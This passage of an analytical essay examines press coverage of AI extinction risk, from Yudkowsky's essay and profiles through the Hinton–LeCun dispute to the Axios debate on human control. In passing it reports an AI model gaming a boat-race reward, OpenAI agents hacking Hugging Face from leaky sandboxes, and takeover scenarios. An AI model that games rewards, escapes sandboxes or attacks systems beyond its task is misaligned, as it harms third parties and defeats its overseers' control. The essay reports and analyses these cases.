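The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised both the letter and the essay at a White House briefing. He began with the letter, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He said a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre gave an ordinary policy answer, mentioning the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and a "comprehensive process" for handling the risks.

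Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whom he didn't name, as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told him that his delivery was "quite something". Doocy said it sounded crazy, but asked whether it was. She referred again to the comprehensive process, a phrase she used five times in the exchange, and said the White House had seen the letter. She ended by thanking him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", the detention of the journalist Evan Gershkovich in Russia.

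In the essay Doocy quoted, Yudkowsky writes that everyone's death is "the most likely result" of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances. Doocy left out both the probability and the superhuman AI, and kept only the condition that development isn't paused. But Yudkowsky also states the outcome as certain near the end of the essay, where he writes that everyone will die if we go ahead.

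Doocy's last question was whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, which is how the danger usually begins in films. Yudkowsky had written in the essay that the danger did not depend on whether AI was conscious.

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* printed the full sentence with its conditions. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* instead treated the exchange as comedy, and the Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) put the press secretary's laugh in its headline.

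Doocy asked Jean-Pierre about the letter and the essay within a few minutes of each other, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The letter, which had a thousand signatures and made a modest request, got a dull answer about policy. The laughs and headlines went to the essay, which had one author and asked for far more. Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre noticed, probably contributed to that reaction.

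### The airstrike sentence

Some of Yudkowsky's natural allies were uneasy about the essay. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one reader compared the briefing to a scene from *Don't Look Up*, a film in which powerful people laugh off an approaching comet. Another was alarmed that a very prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers.

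Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter over the next two days. He told those who said he had called for violence that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that he had stated his proposal's downsides openly so that opponents could argue they were too great. Others had read him as recommending nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He said he meant a conventional attack on a data centre, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate, and gave Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 as a precedent.

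The essay supports Yudkowsky on this point, since he never proposes using nuclear weapons first. But he did write that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, a position readers can find alarming without misunderstanding it.

Writers kept using the airstrikes to identify him. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* did so when contrasting him with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the two long magazine and newspaper pieces discussed below also mention the strikes. None of the three misstates the proposal badly, but a reader who hears only about the strikes may not realise that they are the last resort for enforcing the main proposal, a treaty on computer chips.

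A few writers took the essay seriously as an argument. *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a column in the Asian business daily BusinessWorld, did so eleven days after the essay appeared. The columnist already knew Yudkowsky's warnings from researching a book called *Doom*. In Gans's terms, Yudkowsky had been a suitable source once, so he was easier to use again.

### A report from the group houses

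A year later the *New Yorker* published an article about the people around Yudkowsky. *O.K., Doomer* (Marantz, 2024) focuses on Katja Grace, the lead researcher at the nonprofit AI Impacts, and the dinners she gave in Berkeley. Marantz describes the whiteboard on which she had divided the cooking into steps such as "Chop salad" and "Mix salad". He also mentions the hopped tea, the group houses and their names, the cuddling after dinner, and the guests' habit of asking each other for their p(doom), their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky is a minor figure in the article, a bearded man with a fedora and "a petulant demeanor" who once took off a fat suit on stage to reveal how much weight he had lost.

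Marantz includes a fair amount of argument amid the scene-setting. To explain why an AI might pursue the wrong goal, he describes a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI trained a model to score points in a boat-racing game. The model found a lagoon where it could circle for points, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. Marantz also reports proposals to regulate chips like uranium, and he quotes people who think the doomers are wrong or compromised.

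Some of the gossip is also evidence, because readers need to know about personal ties between funders and the people they fund to judge the movement's independence. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, the foundation's head was engaged to one OpenAI employee, Daniela Amodei, and shared a home with another, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

Marantz's mention of the salad is harder to defend. He gives one sentence to a survey in which Grace's group asked AI researchers about the dangers of their own work, reporting that about half thought their tools might cause civilisation-scale destruction. He doesn't say how many people answered or what the question was, but he does mention that Grace has an eight-page public dating profile. Paul Crowley, one of her guests, later objected mainly that the article focused on the people rather than their ideas.

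### Counting the paragraphs of a profile

*A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky in the *New York Times*, appeared on 12 September 2025. Four days later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Roose had also written the 2023 feature on Anthropic. Yudkowsky resisted being profiled at first because he thinks rational people should care about ideas and not personalities. He agreed partly because he hoped to persuade readers.

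The table sorts the profile's paragraphs by subject, as a check on how the bargain turned out. It uses the 47-paragraph version that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, with light changes, as *DoomsdAI*. Each paragraph counts once, under the subject that most of it is about, and an answer goes with the question that prompted it.

| Main subject | Paragraphs | What they include |
|---|---|---|
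| His life, looks, manner, motives and fiction | 12 | An Orthodox Jewish childhood in Chicago, leaving school after eighth grade, a golden top hat, an erotic fantasy novel |
| His influence and reputation | 10 | Introducing DeepMind's founders to their first major investor, inspiring young people to work in AI |
| What AI will do, with reasons and objections | 16 | Why a smarter AI need not be kinder, whether recent research offers hope |
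| What people should do about it | 9 | A treaty, the lost benefits of a shutdown, the danger of violence by followers |

Another coder might classify half a dozen paragraphs differently. The paragraph about his youthful excitement over the singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, counts as biography here but also explains an idea. Even so, slightly more than half the profile concerns arguments and policy, which is better than a reader would expect from the headline.

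The count doesn't measure how well the article covers Yudkowsky's argument. Roose quotes Sam Altman on Yudkowsky's influence, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on his teenage self-confidence, and Soares on his long-windedness, but no outside researcher on whether the argument is sound. Roose raises sensible objections himself, but they don't show what specialists who disagree with Yudkowsky would say. No paragraph describes an experiment on an AI system. The three ideas that most of the theory depends on get one paragraph each, about a third of the way down: that intelligence doesn't bring benevolence, that a system pursuing almost any goal may adopt harmful means, and that AI might improve itself very suddenly.

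Sympathetic readers such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz were satisfied with the profile. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, his round-up of responses to the book, he called the profile a basic recitation of mostly accurate facts, and thought this was great by the standards of the *Times*.

### What the authors wanted from the publicity

Soares told Wong in the summer of 2025 that he was now much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research. In his announcement, *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, he described the book as concise, at about 60,000 words, written for a broad audience and professionally published, unlike most of what the two had written before. MIRI called it the institute's major attempt to warn policymakers and the general public in a newsletter. MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* quotes Yudkowsky describing the book as probably "the best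 of the desperate hopes remaining".

Before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in 2025, Yudkowsky shortened his beard, exchanged his golden top hat for a newsboy cap and, on a fan's advice, took his erotic novel off Amazon. On publication day, MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) presented endorsements from people outside the AI world, such as Emma Sky, a foreign-policy specialist at Yale. Within days, Yudkowsky and his co-author had appeared on CNN, ABC News Live and Steve Bannon's *War Room*, which suggests they wanted to reach every audience they could. The book reached the *New York Times* best-seller list in early October. In a later fundraising appeal, MIRI described the book and its publicity as something it had never tried before.

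Yudkowsky told Roose that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down, and that anything less was "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". Roose ended the profile with that quote.

### Reviews of the book and reviews of its authors

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, assesses the claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book one at a time. The reviewer had been debating Yudkowsky for years but declined to discuss him as a person, because all that mattered was whether the book was right. The reviewer agreed that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, and compared human plans to contain one to a five-year-old's plan to trap a parent and eat ice cream. Reading the book left the reviewer still uncertain whether developers could shape such a system's goals so that it spared us. The main complaint was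 that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for their claim that nobody can build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own.

Collier, in *More Was Possible*, attacked a different assumption, that AI will jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as Yudkowsky had in *TIME*, that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence. That is plausible if the jump happens, but if AI improves gradually, researchers can practise on weaker systems and learn from their mistakes. Collier found that the book spends two sentences of its introduction on the jump. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier draft of her review that his case doesn't need a sudden jump, and she didn't believe him.

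She also noticed that the book's argument for why AI will have alien values had changed. Yudkowsky and Soares now say the reason is that companies grow AI through training rather than designing it by hand. Yudkowsky had already predicted alien values in 2006, when he expected people to design AI by hand.

Some hostile reviewers also kept to the book's arguments, raising objections that readers can check against the text. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objected that the book offered "a daisy chain of thought experiments" for an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* argued that the proposed strikes could easily start a nuclear war that would wipe out humanity before AI could.

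Other reviewers focused more on Yudkowsky and Soares themselves. Watkins (2025) opened *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, in the *New Statesman*, with Yudkowsky's blogging and fan fiction, under a subheading that traced his warnings to an obsession with death and a fear of a "techno-deity". Torres (2025) accused them both of using AI safety to hide a radical transhumanist agenda in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (transhumanists want to use technology to transform human beings).

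Even a real obsession with death would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous. But Torres also lists forecasts that Yudkowsky got wrong. In 1996 he expected computers to overtake human intelligence in 2021, and he once predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. Those errors are a fair reason to trust his confidence less, though they don't refute an argument he makes on other grounds. The reviewer for Arc also strongly disagreed with the authors' transhumanism and said they played it down in the book, but still considered their case because dismissing it seemed unwise.

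The two most detailed responses came from people who already knew the debate. Collier edits *Asterisk*, a magazine widely read in AI safety, and had been a guest at one of the dinners in the *New Yorker* piece. A general reviewer with a week to read the book has less background and will find it easier to describe a strange author than a disputed premise. This can't be the whole explanation, since *Reason* and *The Spectator* addressed the premise without an insider's background.

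Several writers also used religious language. Roose called Yudkowsky a "doomsday preacher" and his headline called him a prophet, a label Lawfare repeated in its review. Watkins called him a guru. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* began by comparing the world of AI to an arcane religion with its own priests. These words imply that his followers take his conclusions on faith, which is odd because the usual complaint about him is that he argues at enormous length.

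### The most extreme voice, or a founder?

There is good evidence that journalists valued Yudkowsky for being extreme. Doocy took the most frightening line from an essay of several pages. *Robot Wars*, a *Guardian Weekly* feature on people who fear or resist new technology, singled him out as the most pessimistic person interviewed. Roose told readers that Yudkowsky's views were extreme even among AI pessimists.

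But he would also be a reasonable choice for a reporter who had no interest in drama. Collier calls him "inarguably the founder of the field", and Altman has credited him with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. His opponents choose him as well. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) to answer critics who said their work would destroy the world. They found that the AI safety community had no standard argument to respond to, so they responded to its central figure, Yudkowsky.

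He also made himself available. By 2024, according to Marantz, he was using every outlet he could, from a six-minute TED talk to four-hour podcasts. He volunteered statements like "literally everyone on Earth will die."

Comparing Yudkowsky with Soares is one way to test the two explanations. Soares is president of the same institute, co-wrote the same book and holds much the same views. If extreme views were enough to attract reporters, they should have been about as interested in him. Yet the *Times* profiled Yudkowsky, and Soares appears in the profile mainly to joke about his co-author's prose. Soares lacks the founder's history, the Harry Potter novel, the hat and the twenty years of quotable sentences. These seem to explain why reporters choose Yudkowsky, while his extreme views do more to explain which of his sentences they print.

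Yudkowsky was the obvious source for a profile pegged to his own book, but he is a poor guide to what AI safety researchers in general believe. Collier reports that most of them think they can learn something useful from today's systems and have a reasonable chance of avoiding disaster. Yudkowsky's institute has become increasingly isolated in the field he founded. A reporter who mentions only that he founded it invites readers to assume that the rest of the field shares his certainty of disaster.

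## Hinton against LeCun: a scientific disagreement told as a feud

Reporters who quote Yudkowsky on extinction have to explain why readers should listen to him, since he left school after eighth grade, but Geoffrey Hinton needs much less introduction. He helped develop neural networks, the mathematical models loosely based on the brain that underlie ChatGPT, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

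### The godfather and his regrets

Hinton's departure had several news values at once, because a famous man was giving unexpected bad news and had just done something a newspaper could report the same day. His warning also had an advantage over a lifelong critic's, since people usually defend their life's work and readers have some reason to believe a man who speaks against his own. But Hinton's knowledge of how neural networks learn makes him a better witness on what they can do than on how companies and governments will use them in twenty years.

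Reporters called Hinton the "godfather of AI", a name he had before he began warning about the technology. He believed that Andrew Ng had been the first to call him the godfather of deep learning, and Ng was happy to take the credit. While still at Google, Hinton told the *Daily Telegraph* that the name left him "slightly embarrassed", according to a University of Toronto item about the profile. He also said then that automation would benefit everybody in a sensibly organised society. According to Pringle (2023), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all earned the nickname when they won the Turing Award together. The nickname is useful to reporters because readers who have never heard of neural networks can tell from it that the man matters. It also makes the three sound like a family, so any disagreement among them can sound like a family quarrel.

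*'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), published in *Fortune*, put both Hinton's nickname and his regret in the headline. Hinton had expressed the regret in an interview with the *Times*, where he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Most of the worries Prakash reported were about what people might do with AI, and the article didn't mention extinction. Hinton feared that fake text and images would leave the average person unable to tell what was true, and that many jobs would disappear. He also thought companies should not scale the technology up until they understood whether they could control it.

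Hinton had changed his mind mainly about timing, which is less dramatic than disowning his life's work. In a 2021 speech that CNN quoted, he had called autonomous weapons a much more immediate and terrifying prospect than robots taking over, which he thought was very far off. He now told the *Times* that he had once expected AI smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

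The same day, in a tweet reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, Hinton complained that the *Times* reporter had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. CNN reported the correction, but ended its article with an engineer who had little in common with Hinton except having worked at Google and raised an alarm about AI. Google had fired the engineer the year before, after he claimed that one of its AI systems was sentient.

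### One sentence, more than 350 signatures

Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction. More than 350 people signed it, including philosophers, economists, climate scientists and pandemic specialists. According to the center, one aim was to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now see that hundreds of others shared the worry.

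Reporters described this document mainly through its most famous signatories. IT Brew (2023) compared the list to a who's who of corporate leaders. The Business Standard's *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI* first mentioned Sam Altman and other company executives, then "two of the three so-called 'godfathers of AI'", and then professors from Harvard to Tsinghua.

The organisers had encouraged this. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in its first sentence, well ahead of the climate scientists. The reporters' choice was also reasonable. The statement contains no argument, probability or policy, so the only news was who had signed it. The same sentence signed by 350 little-known researchers might have been better evidence of opinion in the field, but it would have received far less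 attention.

The press release also noted that no Meta leaders had signed. LeCun, then at Meta, was the only godfather who had not signed, and IT Brew mentioned his absence. The day after the statement appeared, Pringle still wrote that all three godfathers "aren't thrilled" with how AI was developing. Two weeks later, LeCun said at a press event in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", and Fortune (2023) contrasted him with the other two godfathers.

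### The Munk Debate

Nine days after the Paris event, LeCun defended his view in a sold-out concert hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' event page, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, lists the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the motion against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute.

Tegmark and Bengio argued that people might misuse very capable AI or lose control of it, and that a threat can be existential without being likely. Bengio added that language models had improved much faster than most researchers expected, which left less time to prepare. LeCun replied that future systems would differ from present ones, and that engineers would give them safe objectives and fix their faults along the way, as they had done with other technologies. Mitchell called the extinction scenarios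 ungrounded speculation and reminded the audience that people had often overestimated the dangers of AI before.

Some of this was an argument about the motion itself, because the word "poses" let each side answer a slightly different question. Tegmark mostly claimed that there is a dangerous problem to solve, while LeCun mostly claimed that engineers will solve it. Both could be right, just as an aircraft designer can agree that a badly built engine would kill the passengers and still expect to build a good one.

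Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards a few per cent had moved towards LeCun and Mitchell. The side that gains votes wins a Munk debate, so LeCun and Mitchell won although most of the audience still disagreed with them. Viewers on AI safety forums disagreed about which pair had argued better, and some were astonished by the result. The vote is very weak evidence about AI, because it shows only that a small part of one audience changed its mind.

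### What the scientists dispute

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun agree on more than a debate between them suggests. LeCun said in Paris that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people. In a 2023 Business Insider article, Bengio said that LeCun had accepted that human-level AI could plausibly arrive in a few years to a few decades, and that he himself agreed completely with that timeline. GZERO Media reported that Bengio thought people were exaggerating the scientific divide over existential risk.

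One real disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is whether present methods lead to superhuman AI. LeCun thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, are the wrong route. "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!" he told an audience of scientists, students and decision makers, according to HEC Paris. He wanted researchers to work on systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan. If he is right, companies aren't getting much closer to a machine that could take over by building ever larger language models, and the warnings are premature. Hinton drew the opposite conclusion from the same models. In March 2023 he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. Until recently, he had expected it to take 20 to 50.

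Progress since then has favoured Hinton. As Alexander noted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Proving theorems is different from acting in the physical world, so LeCun may still be right that some abilities need another method. But it is now hard to argue that language models are close to their limits.

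The researchers also disagree about whether people can build safe goals into a machine smarter than themselves. LeCun called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". In his view, people compete for dominance because they evolved to, and a machine would have no such urge unless somebody put it there. This is a good answer to films in which robots hate their makers, but a weaker one to the argument that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off could help a system achieve almost any goal, even if it had no urge to dominate. Hinton is unsure. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said that people might keep smarter systems benevolent, then added, "But maybe not." He also noted that far more researchers were working on making AI better than on keeping it under control.

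They disagree less about timing, and much of that disagreement is about what to do while the timing is unknown. LeCun said in Paris that superhuman machines were many years off and that experts could be trusted to keep them safe. Bengio thinks that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies great caution. A reader could accept every technical claim LeCun made in Paris and still side with Bengio, because the choice depends on how much risk the reader thinks society should accept.

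### Godfathers who can't agree

A quarrel is easier to put in a headline than any of these questions. In October 2023 LeCun posted a message asking experts who didn't believe in the extinction threat to speak up, and Bengio answered him. The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, reported that the godfathers couldn't agree on how dangerous AI was, and put Hinton on "Team AI Might Kill Us All". A few weeks later Benzinga published *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*. The "again" illustrates what Galtung and Ruge called continuity, since readers already knew the characters.

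Benzinga described Hinton and LeCun as taking potshots and stopping just short of name-calling. Hinton was making an argument, though a reader who came for a quarrel would probably have missed it. He wrote that anyone who considered the risk minuscule, as LeCun did, was giving almost no weight to the opinions of many equally qualified experts. Philosophers have written a good deal about how far a person should defer to peers who disagree. LeCun could have replied that agreement among experts means little when none of them has seen what they are forecasting.

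The pattern continued after 2023. Business Insider's *Threat or not?* described how the godfathers "spar". In 2024 LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S.", and TechSpot led its article with the phrase.

Hinton and LeCun themselves seemed to take the dispute more calmly. When Hinton retired from Google, LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and wrote in the caption that people can disagree on important things and "still be good friends". VentureBeat reported this in an article about the pioneers' debate and wrote in a subheading that the friendship was intact.

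### The Fortune interview of October 2026

By the autumn of 2026 LeCun had left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. On 1 October *Fortune* published an interview with him, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The full headline included his view that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "deluded". *Fortune* ran a second article the same day, *AI ‘godfather’ Yann LeCun* (Edwards, 2026). The next day the technology site The Next Web retold the interview in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), as did the Argentine site El Destape in *Está delirando* (Bruno, 2026).

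The table lists LeCun's main claims in Forlini's article and the headlines that used them.

| What LeCun said | Kind of claim | Headlines that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei is "completely deluded" | Personal | All four |
| Amodei is "crazy" | Personal | Edwards |
| AI wiping out humanity doesn't worry him at all | Forecast | Forlini |
| Many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity | Technical | Edwards, who applied it to Amodei |
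| Recent incidents happened because test environments were "leaky and horribly designed" | Technical | None |
| Those incidents were "totally preventable" | Technical | None |
| Effective altruism is "super toxic" | Personal and political | None |
| Warnings of extinction frighten the public and harm the industry | Judgement about publicity | None |

The technical claims deserved more attention. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. Investigators with access to the system's settings and logs can check this claim. LeCun also had support from an OpenAI safety researcher who, according to Forlini, had said that week that the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity was one of the main reasons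 AI might do great harm.

LeCun also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This is more doubtful, and depends on the instructions. If OpenAI gave the agents a task and they attacked another company to complete it, they did what they were asked in a way nobody wanted. Safety researchers have worried about such behaviour at least since OpenAI's boat-racing model learned to go round in circles to collect points. LeCun could be right about the engineering and still be wrong to have no concerns, because a better sandbox would have stopped the attack but wouldn't have stopped an agent from trying it.

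LeCun's evidence about Amodei was much weaker. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. LeCun replied that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which supports effective altruist causes. The marriage is relevant to who influences Anthropic, but it is not evidence that Amodei's forecasts are wrong. LeCun's own position is also relevant, because he was starting an AI company when he called the head of another one deluded.

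The headlines also made some claims more personal than they were in the interview. Forlini reported the cybersecurity remark as a criticism of many labs, but Edwards's headline made it about something Amodei doesn't understand. In Forlini's second paragraph, LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, but in the headline the phrase is about extinction. That change matters less, because he wasn't worried about extinction either. Bruno's headline went furthest. It described a "duro cruce", a harsh clash, between two world figures over the future of the planet, although Forlini had interviewed only one of them. Constantin's headline contained only the insult, although the article's summary mentioned the leaky sandboxes.

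### Who and what the pairing leaves out

A story about two famous scientists leaves little space for the rest of the field. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. People with no worries at all, like LeCun, must therefore be a minority, but a one-against-one story gives their view half the space, much as false balance does. The figures don't show how many respondents were as certain of catastrophe as Yudkowsky. The survey also suggests that many researchers would call the risk serious and keep working in AI, a position that neither man represents.

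Critics concerned mainly with AI's present harms do not fit the feud format well. An ABC News report that appears in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) presents Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, directly after LeCun as another doubter, so someone reading quickly would take them for allies. West called much of the extinction talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". But her institute studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that sell it, which then included LeCun's employer.

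The pairing also simplifies Hinton's views. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he distinguished the danger of AI taking control from the short-term risks of people misusing it, and called the latter very important and very urgent. A reporter who needs someone to oppose LeCun on extinction has no reason to mention those short-term risks, although LeCun and Hinton might well agree about some of them.

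Journalists who present the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun as a feud neglect experiments most of all, and none of the headlines about it mentions one. The two men disagree about whether engineers can build in safe goals, and experimental results bear directly on that question. A researcher can test whether a model tries to leave its sandbox, how often it tries, and whether a change in training makes it stop.

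Still, the disagreement is real. Three people who shared a prize for the same work have reached different conclusions about where it leads, and the public ought to know. LeCun, who knows how the press works, chose the words "preposterously ridiculous", "complete B.S." and "deluded" in front of reporters over several years. Hinton can be sharp too. After LeCun argued for releasing AI models openly, Hinton asked why not open-source nuclear weapons as well, and Benzinga put the joke in a headline. An editor who cut these remarks to keep the coverage scientific would be hiding how the scientists argue.

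A confrontation can also bring out assumptions that each side leaves unstated when it speaks alone. In Toronto, Bengio and Tegmark pressed LeCun, which made it clearer that his optimism relies on engineers finding the faults in a dangerous system before those faults matter. A confrontation that a reporter assembles from separate posts and interviews does less good, because neither side has to answer the other's best point.

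### Two letters instead of a debate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks staged debates are a bad way to settle such questions. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts about AI risk, challenged him on X to a public debate. According to Alexander, podcasters, debating societies and influencers offered to host it before Pinker had replied. Pinker declined, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reduce a complex question to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He had taken part in only one, a Munk Debate on human progress, in which the writer Malcolm Gladwell began by calling his hair effeminate.

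Alexander agreed in his reply of 6 October that live debates are a bad way to find the truth. He said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", and he joked that he couldn't duel Pinker because duelling is illegal in California. He then answered Pinker's arguments in order, which debaters rarely have time to do on stage.

Pinker's first argument was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be increased without limit. He wrote that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that he needed no deeper theory than that. He added that ability at one mental task tends to go with ability at others in people, in several kinds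 of animals and across generations of AI models. This is a strong reply to the claim that "more intelligent" has no useful meaning, but a weaker one to Pinker's point about experiments, since a very intelligent machine might still have to wait months for a laboratory result.

Writing also let each man look up what the other had predicted. Alexander quoted Pinker's doubts about AI progress from 2019, 2022 and 2023, and described what the next models did. Pinker (2026) replied at great length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He opened with *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander had co-written, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker pointed out that 2027, the year its authors had named as most likely, was about six weeks away, though he conceded that their median estimates were later.

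The letters were still partly a fight about honour. Neither writer builds AI systems (Alexander is a psychiatrist), and both relied on other people's research. But a reader of the letters will know which premises are in dispute and which predictions failed. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a blog post written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) called the exchange a brawl and awarded points, even while observing that the two men agreed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

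### The Axios clash over human control

In October 2026 the news site Axios published *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a guide to the heads of the leading AI companies that offered each man's motives as a way to understand his strategy and his conflicts. Mills (2026) reported such a conflict for Axios on 25 November, writing in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that other companies were resisting a view common inside Anthropic. The article's main headline was "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will".

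Mills's unnamed sources said some Anthropic employees thought that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills drew the opposing side only from public remarks. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills acknowledged that neither had mentioned Anthropic.

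Some of her material came from Amodei himself, who had told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI. Mills also reported that he expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions, and that Anthropic said it trained its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. With these qualifications, his position is fairly ordinary. Plenty of people would let a machine drive if it crashed less often than they did, but would still refuse to let it choose their government. The phrase "free will" in the headline came from critics who feared that handing over decisions like driving would lead to handing over decisions like choosing a government.

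Amodei replied on X the same day. In the *Newsweek* article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quoted him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will, and as saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In the Axios article *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) explained that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Anthropic had gone public the week before, so both he and his competitors had a financial interest in how the argument looked.

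Amodei's answer was clear about governing, but The Straits Times noted in a photo caption to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. The supposed sides also shifted quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei. By then Wang, Altman and Amodei had all publicly rejected handing society over to AI. Readers learned very little from the clash about which decisions each company would let its systems make without a person's approval, which was the useful question for a reporter to ask.

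## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost nobody outside the boardroom knew why, but reporters explained the sacking by the disagreement over AI risk that divides Hinton and LeCun. The people who sacked him have since answered questions from interviewers, authors and lawyers, so readers can check that explanation, which they can rarely do with stories about AI risk.

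### Friday to Tuesday

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The board's job was to see that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefited humanity, even if investors lost money. Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, sat on the board with three outsiders who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at Georgetown University.

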